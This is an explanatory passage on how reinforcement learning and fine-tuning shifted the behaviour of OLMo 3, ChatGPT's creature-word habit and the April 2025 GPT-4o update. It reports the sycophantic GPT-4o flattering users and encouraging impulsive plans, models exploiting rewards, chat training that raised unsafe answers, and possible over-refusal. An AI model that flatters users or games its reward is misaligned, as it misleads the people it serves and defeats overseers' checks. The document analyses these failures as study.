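For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used a version of GRPO without the KL term, as several other reasoning recipes do. Ai2 writes that removing the term lets the policy change more freely and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". It kept the limit on each update.

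Ai2 also relied on mixing tasks. When it trained a model only on following precise instructions, higher scores on that skill came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers. Training on a mixture that included mathematics, programming and general chat, with a judge model scoring the chat answers, kept both scores high. The mixture produced lower training rewards in each subject than training on that subject alone, but the final test results were no worse. Ai2 suggests that models exploit the reward less when tasks are mixed.

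The models mostly kept their refusal behaviour through reinforcement learning. The unsafe rate fell in three of the four comparisons in Latif and colleagues' audit and rose by only 0.9 points in the fourth. Some other abilities declined. The smaller Instruct model's accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.7% to 14.1%, while its score on competition mathematics rose from 79.6% to 87.3%. The larger Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8, even though the training mixture rewarded good chat answers.

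### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The other five audited checkpoints, called RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and began reinforcement learning from the base model. Each was trained on a different task.

| Training task | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Following precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
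| Programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% |

The choice of task made a difference of about 45 points. Training on precise instructions removed most of the unsafe answers without a stage of training on curated refusals. The audit doesn't establish why, and a low unsafe rate can result from useless answers as well as refusals. Training on general chat may have had the opposite effect because rewarding helpful answers also encourages helpful answers to harmful requests.

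That last result depends on the judge. In a separate comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 67% of the chat-trained model's answers unsafe, against 50% for the base model. Two other judges rated the chat-trained model slightly safer than the base model, with 31% against 33% from a GPT judge and 21% against 28% from a Claude Opus judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge agreed with Haiku that the chat-trained model was less safe, at 89.0% against 55.4%.

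### What the OLMo 3 comparison can't isolate

No two of the twelve checkpoints differ only in their safety data or only in their KL setting. SFT taught the base model much more than safety. Latif and colleagues also sent requests to the base model as raw text and to the later models in a chat format.

The comparison between Instruct and Think has the same problem, because the branches had different training data and objectives, and the Instruct models could write only 1,024 tokens per answer, against 12,000 for Think. The reinforcement learning results lack a comparison run with the same data and a KL penalty, so the fall in factual recall can't be attributed to dropping the penalty, and the survival of refusals doesn't show that a penalty would have been useless.

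The audit also used only harmful requests, so the low rate after Instruct SFT might include some over-refusal, and the rise after DPO might partly be a correction of it.

### A rewarded habit that spread

OpenAI's models drifted in a much less serious way. From GPT-5.1 onwards, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

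After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The word's overuse became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning answers containing creature words with answers to the same tasks without them. One reward, intended to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

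OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made the words more common, the model's outputs went into later SFT data, and training on those outputs made the words more common still.

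OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

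Selecting good answers for curated data can make such a habit more common. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain an overused word, and developers keep the half that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model tends to give answers with that word higher scores, 80% of them might be kept, and the word would then appear in 3.2% of the curated set. If each new model uses the word as often as its training data does and generates the answers for the next round, the share reaches 8.2% after three rounds, even though each answer looks fine on its own.

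Training a model on its own answers (on-policy data) also has a drawback, because those answers preserve any habits the model has recently picked up. Developers would do better to collect the answers from a version whose behaviour they have already checked, and to compare word frequencies across the whole set as well as read individual answers.

Filtering works in fewer cases, because developers must know what to remove. OpenAI could search for "goblin" once people had complained about it, but even then had to make exceptions, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word filter would not catch a trait that leaves no visible sign in the data, such as those that models passed on through lists of numbers.

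The evidence for the loop is incomplete. OpenAI found the words in the SFT data but did not report a comparison of models trained with and without those examples, so the share of the increase that came from SFT is unknown. GPT-5.5's training also began before OpenAI had identified the faulty reward, and the account does not include results from a model trained after both repairs.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

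In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable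 answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Even when rewards are simply added, changes that look fine separately can together favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.25, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

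Several kinds of test then failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of behaviour and ability generally looked good, and none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

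The user trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added the same kind of signal to the reward, so a model trained on that reward should do well on those ratings.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. These planned changes are to testing, and the post does not describe new reward weights or a retrained model.

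### What outsiders can't see

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first post on sycophancy "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough. But neither the second post nor the goblin account gives a KL coefficient, any reward weights or the share of curated examples in training, and neither reports a comparison in which one of these was changed. They don't mention KL penalties, so neither case is evidence for or against them.

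OpenAI used to publish details of its RLHF training. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported the KL coefficient, the weight of the PTX loss, the amount of data and what happened when they varied the settings. Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing all of these details, as Moonshot AI did when it published Kimi K2 without the coefficient of its PTX loss. When developers release all their data and checkpoints, as with OLMo 3, outsiders can see when behaviour changed, but they need extra training runs to find out why.

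Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o became sycophantic because OpenAI used no KL penalty, because the penalty was too weak, or because even a strong one could not offset the new reward. They also can't tell whether the training included examples of candid disagreement that the reward then overrode. In the goblin case, they can't separate the effect of removing the reward from the effect of filtering the data.

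Measuring a closed model's behaviour from outside is also difficult. In Latif and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the AILuminate requests. That figure counts a request as safe if the model returned nothing or OpenAI's systems blocked the exchange, which happened for 17.6% of requests. Of the answers the judge read, 3.0% were unsafe. The difference is small, but it means a low rate reflects the filters around a model as well as its training.

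Both of OpenAI's accounts concern habits that users or employees could notice in ordinary conversation. Subtler drift might never prompt an investigation, so a lack of similar reports from other developers doesn't show that their safeguards work.
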